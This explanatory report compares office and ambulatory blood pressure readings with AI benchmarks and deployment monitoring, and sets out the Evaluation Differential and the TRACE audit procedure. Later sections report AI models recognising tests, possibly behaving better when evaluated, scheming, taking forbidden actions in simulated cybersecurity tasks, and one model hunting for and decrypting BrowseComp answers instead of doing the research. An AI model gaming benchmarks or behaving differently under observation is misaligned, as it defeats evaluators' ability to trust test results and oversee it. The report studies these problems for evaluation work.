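# Office and ambulatory blood pressure as a model for testing and monitoring AI systems

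## Office and ambulatory readings, and their counterparts in AI evaluation

Doctors measure blood pressure mainly in two ways. An office reading comes from a cuff on the patient's arm during a clinic visit. Ambulatory monitoring uses a portable cuff that inflates automatically during the patient's ordinary day and night. The two often disagree. Some people have high pressure only in front of a doctor, and others only away from one. Researchers have known about this gap for more than eighty years, and they have names for it, numerical cut-offs, and a good deal of data on which reading better predicts later illness.

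People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar gap, and their field is much younger. They mostly measure a system on fixed sets of tasks and in staged tests, but what matters is how it behaves with real users. Blood pressure is a useful comparison because medicine has had to work through every step, from deciding what to measure to deciding when a second kind of measurement is worth the money. The analogy could fail at any step, so each one needs its own evidence from AI.

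### What an office reading is

Pressure in the arteries rises and falls with every heartbeat. Systolic pressure is the peak, when the heart contracts, and diastolic pressure is the low point between beats. Doctors record both in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg) and write systolic first, as in "120/80".

*Investigation and management of young-onset hypertension* (Kulkarni, Faconti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the British and Irish procedure for measuring blood pressure properly. The patient sits silent and rested, with an empty bladder, a supported back and the arm propped at heart height. The inflatable part of the cuff should go round 80 to 100% of the arm. Staff take at least three readings, one or two minutes apart, and average the last two. They repeat this on several other occasions before making a diagnosis.

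Most clinics now use an automatic device instead of a stethoscope. *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Jones et al., 2025), the current American guideline, explains how it works. The device senses small oscillations in the cuff as it inflates or deflates. The point where these are largest gives the mean pressure in the artery, and the manufacturer's own algorithm then estimates the systolic and diastolic pressures. Those two figures are therefore partly inferred, and the guideline accepts only devices that have been validated against a reference standard.

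Readings are repeated because pressure varies randomly from minute to minute and the first reading in a series tends to be the highest. *White Coat Hypertension & Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Townsend and Cohen, 2024) gives an example from one sitting in which the readings were 131/75, then 126/74 two minutes later, then 125/74. Averaging reduces the random variation, but it cannot remove an error that all the office readings share, and the doctor turned out to be a source of such an error.

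### The doctor in the room

A 1940 study by Ayman and Goldshine found that many patients have higher blood pressure in the clinic than at home, as Nobre and Mion Junior (2016) recount in *Ambulatory Blood Pressure Monitoring*. But this comparison doesn't establish why, because the time of day and the person taking the reading also differ, and the patient has just travelled to the clinic.

In 1983 Giuseppe Mancia and colleagues in Milan found a way round this. While patients lay in bed, a monitor inside the radial artery at the wrist recorded their blood pressure continuously. A doctor they had never met came in on a planned visit and inflated an ordinary cuff on the other arm. The recording covered the minutes before the visit as well as the visit itself, so the researchers could compare each patient's pressure before and during it.

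In the 1983 study, systolic pressure rose by roughly 27 mm Hg, diastolic pressure by 15 mm Hg and heart rate by about 16 beats a minute within about two minutes of the doctor's arrival, according to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site. These figures are consistent with the account by Townsend and Cohen, who pool the study with a second one by the same group. The two studies included 94 patients, some with normal blood pressure and some with untreated high blood pressure. Systolic pressure rose by 17 to 27 mm Hg and diastolic by 15 to 19 mm Hg. The rise peaked by the fourth minute and had mostly gone by the end of a visit of 10 to 15 minutes. It happened in almost everyone, whatever their age, sex or starting pressure.

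Two details matter for what comes later. Inflating the cuff had no effect of its own on the pressure inside the artery, so the trouble lay with the visitor and not with the instrument. And when a nurse came in place of the doctor, the rise was only 40 to 50% as large. (The doctor was a man and the nurse a woman, so this does not tell us whether profession or sex made the difference.)

*Doctor-elicited blood pressure rises at the time of sphygmomanometric blood pressure assessment* (Mancia, Parati and colleagues, 1985) examined whether patients get used to a doctor's visits. Blood pressure was recorded from inside the artery for two days in 16 inpatients with mildly high pressure, during which an unfamiliar doctor made four ten-minute visits. The peak rises in mean pressure were 22.6, 20.3, 19.3 and 21.4 mm Hg, so the effect hardly declined from visit to visit. Within each visit, though, it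 had dropped to between 15 and 28% of its peak by the tenth minute. The sample was tiny and the visits were close together, so the study leaves open what happens with a family doctor the patient has known for twenty years.

This report uses two terms to describe this pattern in both blood pressure measurement and AI evaluation. The usual level is the long-run average of a quantity under ordinary conditions. A context effect is the systematic difference between readings in the test setting and that usual level. Taking more readings in the same setting does not remove a context effect, so a clinic could take fifty office readings, estimate a patient's average office pressure very precisely, and still be wrong about the patient's usual level.

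Newer work supports the basic finding but makes its size less certain. *Sympathetic Neural Mechanisms Underlying Attended and Unattended Blood Pressure Measurement*, a study of nerve activity, compared automatic readings taken with a doctor present and with the patient alone. The doctor's presence triggered a fight-or-flight reaction, but measurement alone did not. Peak systolic pressure was about 14 points lower without the doctor, according to the American Heart Association's *How a doctor's presence may alter blood pressure readings* (2021). But Jones and colleagues note that the few randomised trials on the question typically found no difference between automated readings with and without a clinician when staff followed a standard protocol, so a strict routine may shrink the effect considerably.

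### Measuring an ordinary day

An ambulatory monitor measures blood pressure outside the clinic as the patient goes about normal life. The patient wears an automatic cuff, usually for 24 hours, that inflates every 15 to 30 minutes by day and every 30 to 60 minutes at night. Doctors get an average for the whole period and separate averages for waking and sleep, and can see how far pressure falls overnight and how sharply it rises in the early morning. Even a carefully conducted office visit cannot measure pressure during sleep.

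With such monitors, researchers could count the people whose blood pressure was high only in the clinic. Thomas Pickering, the physician who coined the term "white-coat hypertension", and his colleagues did this in *How common is white coat hypertension?* (1988). They took daytime readings from 292 untreated patients with borderline hypertension, meaning that their diastolic pressure in the clinic stayed between 90 and 104 mm Hg. Twenty-one percent, about 61 people, had normal daytime pressure, based on readings from people without hypertension. The researchers believed this was the first attempt at such an estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

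The 21% is a share of people with borderline clinic readings, so it does not directly measure how common the effect is in the general population. Nobre and Mion Junior put the share among people with raised office pressure at 15 to 30%, which is consistent with the early figure. Findings about which patients show the effect have been less consistent. In 1988, patients whose pressure was high only in the clinic were more often female, younger, lighter and more recently diagnosed than those whose pressure was high in both places. Townsend and Cohen describe a later study of over 2,000 people that also found the effect more often in women, but found it more often in older patients.

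The patients' rise in pressure seemed fairly specific to the doctor's office, and it was stronger with a physician than with a technician. Away from the clinic, their pressure was not unusually variable over the day and did not rise unusually at work, so they were not simply people whose pressure rose sharply under any strain.

Subtracting a constant from office readings does not reliably give a patient's ambulatory pressure, because the gap between the two varies from patient to patient. *Use of non-invasive ambulatory blood pressure monitoring* (1990) reports that among 475 untreated patients diagnosed with hypertension, daytime ambulatory pressure averaged 15/7 mm Hg below the office figure, but the gap tended to be widest in the patients with the highest office readings. Subtracting the average difference would therefore correct too little for some patients and too much for others, and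 it would move the estimate in the wrong direction for anyone whose pressure is higher outside the office.

### White-coat and masked hypertension

White-coat hypertension is blood pressure that is high in the office and normal outside it. Masked hypertension is the reverse. Both definitions need a cut-off between normal and high, which varies by country. The cut-off also depends on where the reading is taken, because guideline committees match each out-of-office cut-off to an office level.

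| Guideline | Office | Daytime ambulatory | 24-hour ambulatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and Irish, 2024 (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 140/90 | 135/85 | 130/80 |
| American, 2025 (Jones and colleagues) | 130/80 | 130/80 | 125/75 |

Pressure counts as high if either number reaches its cut-off. Most of the research literature uses the figures in the first row. Both recent European guidelines keep 140/90 for the office, while the Americans have used 130/80 since 2017. A European commentary, *2025 AHA/ACC … guideline for the prevention, detection, evaluation and management*, describes the resulting lack of a common language as regrettable. *Baxdrostat*, a 2025 review of a blood pressure drug, reports that the 2024 European guideline also added a category of "elevated" pressure below the hypertension line, from 120 to 139 systolic or 70 to 89 diastolic.

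The choice of cut-off can change a diagnosis even when the patient's readings stay the same. Townsend and Cohen describe an untreated 44-year-old man whose office pressure is 136/77 mm Hg and whose daytime ambulatory average, over 28 readings, is 123/73. He has white-coat hypertension by the American cut-offs but is normal in both settings by the British and Irish ones. The gap between his two readings is 13/4 mm Hg under either rule. The distinction between the size of a gap and the category assigned to it will matter just as much for readings taken on software.

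Masked hypertension is the harder of the two to find because the office reading is normal and gives no reason to test further. Nobre and Mion Junior put its prevalence at 10 to 40% among people who take no blood pressure drugs, a range wide enough to suggest that the studies looked at rather different groups. Kulkarni and colleagues report that it is more common in men, smokers and heavier people. It is also the more worrying of the two because it is more strongly linked with heart disease and death.

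### The same distinction in AI

The closest AI counterpart to an office reading is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators measure different systems under the same conditions. Suppose a shop wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions, but its owner worries that the assistant will invent refund policies. An evaluator could ask the assistant 500 questions about refunds and have a grader (a person or another AI model) label each answer as correct or invented. The evaluator could also have an actor play a customer who insists that a manager promised a refund.

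Deployment is the use of the system by real users for real purposes. In deployment, customers paste in half an email, switch languages, or return annoyed after twenty messages. The 2% invention rate on the 500 questions may not hold for them, and testing the system on another 5,000 questions in the same style would not show whether it does.

Evaluators have two ways to get closer to a system's behavior in real use. Deployment-like measurement tests a system, before or after release, on inputs and in surroundings that closely match those of real use. For example, a shop might run a new assistant on last month's customer conversations, with nothing in them to suggest a test. Deployment monitoring repeatedly measures a released system on its real traffic, for instance by grading 200 randomly chosen conversations every week.

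| Blood pressure | AI system |
|---|---|
| Usual level of a patient's pressure | Rate of a behaviour in ordinary use |
| Office reading | Score on a benchmark or staged test |
| Ambulatory monitoring | Deployment-like measurement; deployment monitoring |
| Cuff and its algorithm | Grader |
| Effect of the doctor's presence | Effect of test conditions on behaviour |
| White-coat hypertension | Test looks worse than ordinary use |
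| Masked hypertension | Test looks better than ordinary use |
| Stroke, heart attack, death | Harm or failure in real use |

The table lists two counterparts to ambulatory monitoring because an AI system has no ordinary use to measure until it is released, whereas a patient already has a daily life that a monitor can record. This creates a trade-off that medicine rarely faces in the same form. Before release, evaluators have to simulate ordinary use, and they may simulate it wrongly. After release, they can measure actual use, but users are already exposed to any problems that turn up.

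The row on the grader is a closer fit than it may seem, because a cuff measures systolic pressure indirectly, as a grader does honesty or harm. Each turns a signal into a label using a rule that can be wrong, so each needs checking against a more accurate measure. A faulty grader would distort the readings both in testing and in use, possibly by different amounts.

### A sample of one day

Ambulatory monitoring takes readings at intervals, though people often call it "continuous", as *Baxdrostat* does before giving the actual schedule. If daytime runs from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., the usual intervals produce between 40 and 80 readings in 24 hours. The recording counts as valid if at least 70% of the planned readings succeed, with a minimum of 20 by day and 7 by night. A heart at 70 beats a minute beats about 100,000 times in 24 hours, and Nobre and Mion Junior list the lack of a beat-by-beat record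 among the method's limits. Continuous recording requires a line into the artery, as in Milan.

An ambulatory recording also covers only about one day. Townsend and Cohen cite a Spanish registry of untreated patients who had both office and ambulatory measurements more than once. Among those with white-coat hypertension, 89% still had it when the measurements were repeated within a month, but only 42% did when the typical interval was 11 months. Some of that drop must reflect real change in the patients and not just day-to-day variation, but either way a single good recording does not stay reliable for long.

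The proper counterpart of ambulatory monitoring in AI is a sampled audit of real use, in which graders score a limited number of interactions. Grading every interaction as it happens would be closer to an arterial line, which measures blood pressure continuously. A company that stores a complete log of its traffic may still have only a sample of measurements, because a stored conversation is not a measurement until a grader has looked at it. The timing of the sample also matters. The cuff inflates on a schedule, whether the patient is arguing or asleep. An audit that looked only at conversations with complaints would resemble a monitor that ran only when the patient felt ill.

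AI evaluators have a harder task in one respect. Every cuff reading carries information about the patient's average blood pressure, so fifty readings can estimate it well. But many of the AI behaviours that people worry about are rare yes-or-no events, and an audit that is adequate for common faults can have little chance of detecting them. If the shop's assistant does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 10,000, a random audit of 200 conversations has about a 2% chance of including at least one case. A full year of such weekly audits, 10,400 conversations in all, has about a 65% chance.

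### Which way the terms point

High blood pressure is bad, so a reading that is higher in the office also looks worse there. In AI evaluation, a higher score can be bad, as with the rate of invented policies, or good, as with the rate of solved tasks. A white-coat result is therefore one in which the system looks worse in the test than in ordinary use, whether its score is higher or lower, and a masked result is one in which it looks better in the test. If a coding system solves 60% of benchmark tasks and 75% of comparable tasks at work, the result is white-coat. If an assistant invents a policy in 2% of test answers and 6% of real ones, the result is masked.

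The terms also don't identify the cause of a result. "White-coat" suggests a nervous patient reacting to an examiner, but an AI system's reaction to being tested can produce a masked result instead. For example, a system with evaluation awareness, meaning that it can tell a test from real use or tends to say so, might behave better under test than elsewhere. A masked result can also occur without such awareness, if the benchmark questions are easier than the ones customers ask.

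## Deciding what the measurement should estimate

An office blood pressure reading of 142 may be accurate for a patient in front of a doctor but far from the same patient's pressure on an ordinary afternoon. To judge the reading, we need to know which of these the doctor wanted to measure. JCGM's *2.3 measurand*, an entry in the international vocabulary maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines the "measurand" as the quantity someone intends to measure. A note to the entry adds that the conditions of measurement can change the thing under study. For example, connecting a voltmeter to a battery can lower the voltage between the terminals. An engineer who knows the internal resistances can calculate the original voltage. A doctor has no such formula for the pressure a patient would have had with nobody else there, and someone testing an AI system has no formula for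 how it would have behaved outside the test.

### Averages that settle on the wrong number

A simple model of a reading has three parts:

reading = usual level + context effect + random variation

The standard model in epidemiology has only two terms. Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, describes a reading as a person's long-term average plus an error unrelated to that average. The error comes partly from the device and partly from real changes in the body over time. Berglund notes that calibration can sometimes correct a systematic error, but nobody can correct the random error in one person's reading.

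Averaging more office readings reduces random error but does not remove the office's effect on blood pressure. Suppose a patient's usual systolic pressure is 128 mm Hg, the office adds 14, and single office readings scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of 10. The average of *n* independent readings then has a standard error of 10/√*n*, which is roughly how far it typically falls from the long-run office average. The standard error is 5.8 for three readings and 1 for a hundred, but both averages centre on 142, which is 14 above the patient's usual pressure.

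| Office readings averaged | Standard error | Typical distance from 128 | Chance that the average is 140 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 17.2 | 58% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 15.1 | 64% |
| 100 | 1 | 14.0 | 98% |

The third column combines the standard error with the office effect (as the square root of the sum of their squares), and it barely improves between three readings and a hundred. The last column, which assumes bell-shaped scatter, shows that the extra readings make a likely misdiagnosis nearly certain under the British and Irish office cut-off of 140. The average of three readings taken outside the office, with the same scatter and no context effect, would typically be off by only 5.8.

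Two readings taken a minute apart resemble each other, so averaging them helps less than the formula implies. The context effect also changes over time. In the 1985 study by Mancia and colleagues, it faded within each ten-minute visit and came back at the next one.

If a doctor measured a patient's context effect once and subtracted it from later readings, even that individual correction would go out of date. In *The long-term reproducibility of the white-coat effect on blood pressure*, researchers measured the gap between office and home pressure twice, four years apart, in 153 untreated people from Ohasama, Japan. The group's average systolic gap fell by only 0.17 mm Hg, but individuals' gaps were much less stable. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when people keep their differences from one another and near 0 when they don't, was 0.41 for the gap, against 0.74 for home pressure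 itself.

### Two meanings of "the effect of the office"

The context effect in this model is a difference between readings, and the same difference can have several causes. Parati, Ulian and colleagues (1998), in *Difference between clinic and daytime blood pressure*, tested whether the difference reflects the patient's reaction to the doctor. They recorded pressure continuously from a finger in 28 outpatients with hypertension, before and during a clinic visit. Systolic pressure rose by 38 mm Hg at its peak. But the ordinary clinic reading exceeded the daytime ambulatory average by only 11 mm Hg, and this gap was unrelated to the size of the rise.

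The two figures were always likely to differ in size, because a peak is higher than an average and because an ordinary day has its own strains, such as stairs and work. The lack of a relation between them is more interesting, although 28 patients are too few to rule out a weak one. It suggests that how far off the office reading is and how the doctor's presence affects the patient are separate questions. The gap between office and ambulatory readings measures the office reading's error. Measuring the doctor's effect requires a comparison in which little changes except the doctor's presence, like the Milan recordings of patients lying in bed. AI evaluators face the same two questions, and they often have an earlier choice to make as well.

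### What an evaluator might want to know about an AI system

The owner of the shop with the refund assistant may want to know whether the assistant can work out a complicated refund at all, how often it invents a policy when ordinary customers write in, or whether it would ever do something disastrous, such as sending one customer's card details to another. These are different measurands, and a good test for one can be a poor test for the others.

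Whether the assistant can work out the refund is a question about capability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. They contrast it with a propensity, a tendency to behave in some way. A model may be able to explain how to build a bioweapon but refuse to. Someone measuring capability wants favourable conditions, with clear instructions and good tools, even if ordinary use looks different. Similarly, a doctor who wants to know how hard a heart can work puts the patient on a treadmill, because a monitor worn through a quiet day would not show this.

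Ambulatory monitoring is suited to measuring the assistant's usual rate of inventing policies. This rate is an average over ordinary conditions, which can be estimated from a sample of those conditions and distorted by a test setting.

That average depends heavily on which conditions count as ordinary. Suppose the assistant invents a policy in 1% of routine questions and 20% of arguments. If arguments make up 5% of conversations, the overall rate is about 2%. If they make up 30%, the rate is 6.7%, even though the assistant's behavior within each kind of conversation hasn't changed. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticize most existing measures of propensity for reducing a tendency to one rate that shifts with the benchmark's mix of situations.

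Their alternative is to place the model on a scale for each tendency and to give each task a band of acceptable positions on it. One of their examples offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, so a model can fail by being too cautious or too reckless. In their formula the probability of success is proportional to

σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

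where θ is the model's position, *l* and *u* are the ends of the band, *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The product is high inside the band and low on either side. The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other, and found that positions estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. If this worked for real use, an evaluator could measure the tendency once and calculate the usual level for any mix of customers. But they fitted the scales on easy multiple-choice questions, which is a long way from a month of customer emails.

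It takes even less work to describe a situation to the model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are a poor guide to how AI agents behave, meaning models connected to software that lets them take actions. In a questionnaire, a researcher might tell the model that it will be replaced tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a chatty email about an upgrade, and would have to work out from these that it was about to be replaced. It could also do many more things than answer yes or no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that whether the answers predict agents' behavior is an empirical question.

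The card details call for different methods again, because an average is little guide to an event so rare that it may never appear in the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Deliberately searching for failures finds more of them, but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such a search doesn't give the probability of a failure under any independently chosen set of prompts.

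### How far a benchmark score reaches

A benchmark score is ambiguous even setting deployment aside. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain, because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

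Generalized accuracy still isn't the usual level, since "similar questions" means questions similar to the benchmark's. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. A second measure gave nearly the same result. Finding no harm on such a benchmark therefore supports no conclusion about deployment without a further assumption linking the two. Running more prompts of the same kind doesn't supply that assumption, just as taking a hundred office readings doesn't establish a patient's usual blood pressure. However, the comparison covers ordinary traffic, while claims about catastrophic misuse concern the small malicious part of it.

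A case from health care shows how many things a raw gap can contain. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial of language models as medical assistants. Given a complete description written by doctors, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. When people used the models for help, the figure was 34%, no better than for people without them. Raman and colleagues split the 61-point fall into steps:

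| Conditions | Accuracy | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' descriptions, single message | 95% | – |
| Patients' own descriptions, single message | 83% | 12 |
| Patients' own descriptions, several messages | 64% | 19 |
| Real users making the final decision | 34% | 30 |

Raman and colleagues offer the split between the first two falls as a rough guide to what needs testing, and it would change if the steps came in another order. That would not affect their larger point that a better benchmark could capture the first 31 points, while the last 30 depend on what people do with the answer. The relevant figure is about 64% for an evaluator who wants to know how often the model is right in conversation, and 34% for one who wants to know how often its users end up right.

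### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, isolate one part of such gaps. They present the same tasks to the same model in two kinds of context. Test-like contexts have the marks of an evaluation, such as benchmark formatting. "Deployment-continuous" contexts approximate ordinary use. A context here includes the model's standing instructions, its tools and the wording around the task. For a given behaviour, the Evaluation Differential (ED) is

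ED = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>

where *P*<sub>T</sub> is the average score in test-like contexts and *P*<sub>D</sub> the average score in deployment-continuous ones. If the shop's assistant invents policies in 2% of test answers and 6% of real ones, and the questions are the same, ED is −4 percentage points. (Raman and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed.) Each behaviour has its own ED, and a model has no single overall figure.

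ED holds the tasks fixed, so it covers only part of the gap between a test score and the usual level. It leaves out the part that arises because customers' questions differ from the benchmark's. This makes it more like the Milan bedside comparison than office minus ambulatory pressure. If the benchmark's questions are too easy, its scores could be far above the usual level in deployment even when ED is zero.

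Vishwarupe and colleagues also define a normalised ED, which divides the raw figure by the pooled standard deviation of the scores so that evaluators can compare behaviours scored on different scales. They advise reporting the raw figure too. In the shop's case, the normalised figure alone could mislead, because it is about −0.2, a small effect by the usual convention, although the assistant invents three times as many policies in use as in the test.

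The same response to the same task should get the same score in both contexts, unless the context is part of what the evaluator is scoring. Suppose the assistant invents policies 6% of the time in both contexts, but the grader catches every case in tidy test answers and only half of them in long, messy conversations. The measured rates will be 6% and 3%, giving an ED of +3 points that comes entirely from the grader, since the assistant's behaviour is the same.

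The paper's one formal result is that an average over mixed contexts cannot reveal ED. The proof uses two hypothetical models, one that always shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and never in deployment-continuous ones, and another that shows it half the time in both. An evaluator who draws half the contexts from each kind and averages the results gets 0.5 for both models, even though ED is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Similarly, a patient whose blood pressure is 142 in the office and 128 outside has the same pooled average as one who is at 135 everywhere, if half the readings come from each setting.

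This is one equation with two unknowns, and it doesn't show that any real model behaves like the first one. The remedy is to report the two contexts separately, but most benchmarks can't do that because all their contexts are test-like, so they provide no data on *P*<sub>D</sub>.

### What happens to a safety claim

A difference between contexts weakens some conclusions more than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four types, illustrated here with the shop's figures of 2% and 6%.

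| Type | Example of a claim | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | "The assistant can invent a refund policy." | The claim stands, because the assistant did so in the test. |
| Degraded | "It invents a policy in 2% of customers' conversations." | The test constrains the plausible range but doesn't support the exact figure. |
| Inverted | "It does so in fewer than 5% of customers' conversations." | The claim holds only for the test. In use it is false. |
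| Undetermined | Any claim where nobody can estimate ED | A weakened claim, with a note of the evidence it needs. |

A test can also give a stable upper or lower limit on the rate of a behavior in use. If the actor who plays a customer pushes harder than real customers do, and evaluators have checked that this makes the system invent policies more often, then the rate in the test is an upper limit on the rate in use. A deliberately unrealistic test can therefore support a useful claim if evaluators know whether it overestimates or underestimates the rate.

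For the inverted type, they work through a test for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The model schemes in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims a rate of at most 10% in deployment. If the test setting suppresses scheming so that ED is −20 points, then *P*<sub>D</sub> = 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the claim fails. In general, a claim that the deployment rate is at most τ fails when ED is below *P*<sub>T</sub> − τ. Here that threshold is −5 points, so a difference of just over five points would make the claim false even though the test rate is half the claimed maximum.

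The 25% was calculated from an assumed ED, not measured. The formula shows only what would follow if real models suppressed bad behaviour under test. Finding out whether they do requires experiments.

### Carrying out the audit

To put the idea into practice, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a procedure called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). An auditor would:

1. Write the claim in measurable form, with the behaviour, the scoring rule, the intended deployment and the model version.
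2. Build the two sets of contexts, ask raters who don't know which is which to tell them apart, and list the features that give the test away.
3. Collect whatever evidence of test recognition is accessible, including differences in behaviour, the model's own remarks and, where the developer allows it, its internal representations.
4. Run the same tasks in the deployment-continuous contexts, estimate ED with its uncertainty, and remove the suspected cues one at a time to see which ones change it.
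5. Publish the original claim next to the version that the evidence supports.

Behaviour takes priority over the other evidence, partly because outsiders can measure it without the developer's help and partly because a model may internally represent that it is being tested without acting any differently.

The second step is the weak point, because the model may be able to tell the contexts apart even if the raters can't. Some tasks also have no ordinary setting to imitate. A competition puzzle or a custom-built attack scenario may exist only as a test, in which case the auditor has to stop and call the claim undetermined. This is a bigger problem for claims about how a model would behave in a dangerous situation that hasn't yet come up in real use than for claims about capability, since finding out whether a model can solve the puzzle at all doesn't require *P*<sub>D</sub>.

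Even where ordinary use exists, somebody has to define it. Doctors face a mild version of this problem, since they can average blood pressure over the waking hours or over the full 24. But a patient has only one daily life to sample, while a general-purpose model may work for thousands of businesses and have a different usual level of the measured behavior in each. The result also depends on whether evaluators count messages or conversations. An assistant that invents a policy in 1% of its messages will do so at least once in about 18% of twenty-message conversations, if the messages are independent. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend trying several plausible definitions of deployment and checking that the estimate doesn't depend on any one of them.

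They also worry that a developer that alone defines the deployment contexts could pick ones in which its model does well, so they want independent auditors to be able to contest the definition. They applied TRACE retrospectively, using the public records of three incidents. None of those records included the same tasks run under matched deployment conditions, so a full audit with a leading AI developer, which they describe as the most immediate priority, was still to be done.

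## Taking the test reading and checking how test conditions change it

An evaluator who wants to find out how a test changes behaviour first has to run the test well, because errors from careless technique can look like effects of the setting. Clinics have the same problem when they measure blood pressure, and they deal with it mostly by following a routine.

### What a careful office reading removes

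Each step of the office routine deals with particular errors.

| Step | Errors it removes |
|---|---|
| Rest, silence and an empty bladder | Short-lived rises from walking, talking or discomfort |
| Supported back, arm at heart height | Rises from muscle effort, and false increases when the arm hangs low |
| A cuff that fits the arm | Readings that are too high from a small cuff or too low from a large one |
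| Several readings on several days | Most of the random variation, and the high first reading |
| An automatic device, with no staff in the room | The reaction to a doctor or nurse, and a listener's habit of rounding |

Such errors can be large. Blood is about one-thirteenth as dense as mercury, so an arm that hangs 10 cm too low adds about 8 mm Hg to both the systolic and the diastolic pressure. If a clinic always let the arm hang, many patients would appear to have white-coat hypertension because of their arm position rather than a reaction to the doctor.

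The randomised trials suggest that leaving the patient alone with the device may add little to good technique. With or without staff in the room, the patient is still in a clinic, and even perfect technique gives the pressure of someone sitting quietly in a chair, which can be lower than the same person's pressure at work. The routine makes readings comparable between patients and visits by keeping conditions the same, so the readings don't show how pressure changes over ordinary days.

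### Standardising an AI test

An evaluator standardizes a test of an AI system by fixing the model version, instructions, tools, time limit and scoring method. Getting any of these wrong can cause an error as basic as measuring blood pressure with the arm too low.

The model version matters most, because a test of one model may be poor evidence about another. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, recounts how Meta submitted an experimental chat model to LMArena, a public leaderboard, in April 2025. It briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different model under nearly the same name.

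Limits on working time can also hide behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran eight models through simulated cybersecurity tasks. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, reasoned at such length that it ran out of room in 153 of 200 runs. The researchers think its rate of forbidden actions could have been higher if it had been able to continue.

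Graders need checking as well. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an AI grader looked for signs that models were sabotaging safety research and flagged a small share of runs. People then read some of the flagged runs and judged every one they read to be a false alarm. Without that check, the study would have reported a low rate of sabotage when it had found none.

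Repeated runs are the counterpart of repeated cuff readings. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can behave well in one run and badly in the next. UK AISI ran Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, five times through each of 100 scenarios. Runs of the same scenario are not independent, so these 500 runs provide less information than 500 independent readings would. In the extreme case, if a model always misbehaved in 60 of the scenarios and never in the other 40, the repeats would add nothing. The estimated misbehavior rate across similar scenarios would then have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 2 if all 500 runs were independent.

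### How a test can shift behaviour

Even a well-run test can bring out behaviour that differs from ordinary use, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the model noticing the test. Evaluators often pick hard inputs because easy ones reveal little. A shop that tests its assistant only on disputed refunds will find more invented policies than its customers do, which is a white-coat result. Very hard tasks may also change how a model approaches its work. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) suggests that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules because the permitted methods have all failed.

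The format of a question can also matter. Benchmark questions are often short, complete and multiple-choice. A model may be better at these than at answering an unfinished email with no order number, in which case the test result masks its weaker performance in use.

A system with internet access can also look for the answer key. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes looked online for the benchmark's answers and tried to decrypt the stored data instead of doing the research. Getting a correct answer this way takes considerable skill, but not the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Ordinary research questions have no answer key, so this behavior can make the score overstate how well the model would do in real use, by an amount that depends on how many questions are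 affected.

In the BrowseComp case, the model had to work out that it was facing a benchmark before it could search for the answers. Evaluators worry most about this ability, because a model that recognises a test could behave differently throughout.

### Measuring recognition

Evaluation awareness includes a model's ability to recognize a test and its habit of mentioning one, and researchers measure these separately. To measure the ability, they show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Ferrara cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To measure the habit, they count how often a model mentions being tested when nobody has asked. Neither measurement shows whether the model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested.

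The UK AISI case study used both measures on tests for research sabotage. The models played research assistants inside an AI company, while other models simulated the users and the results of software commands. To find out what made the tests recognisable as tests, Souly and colleagues separated the task from its surroundings. They summarised each job in records of their own staff's real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, then had models carry out the same jobs in the simulated surroundings.

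When the tasks were the same, the models could hardly tell which transcripts came from a test. Most did worse than chance when asked to pick the test transcript from a pair, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to identify, and the models often pointed out that these tasks were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

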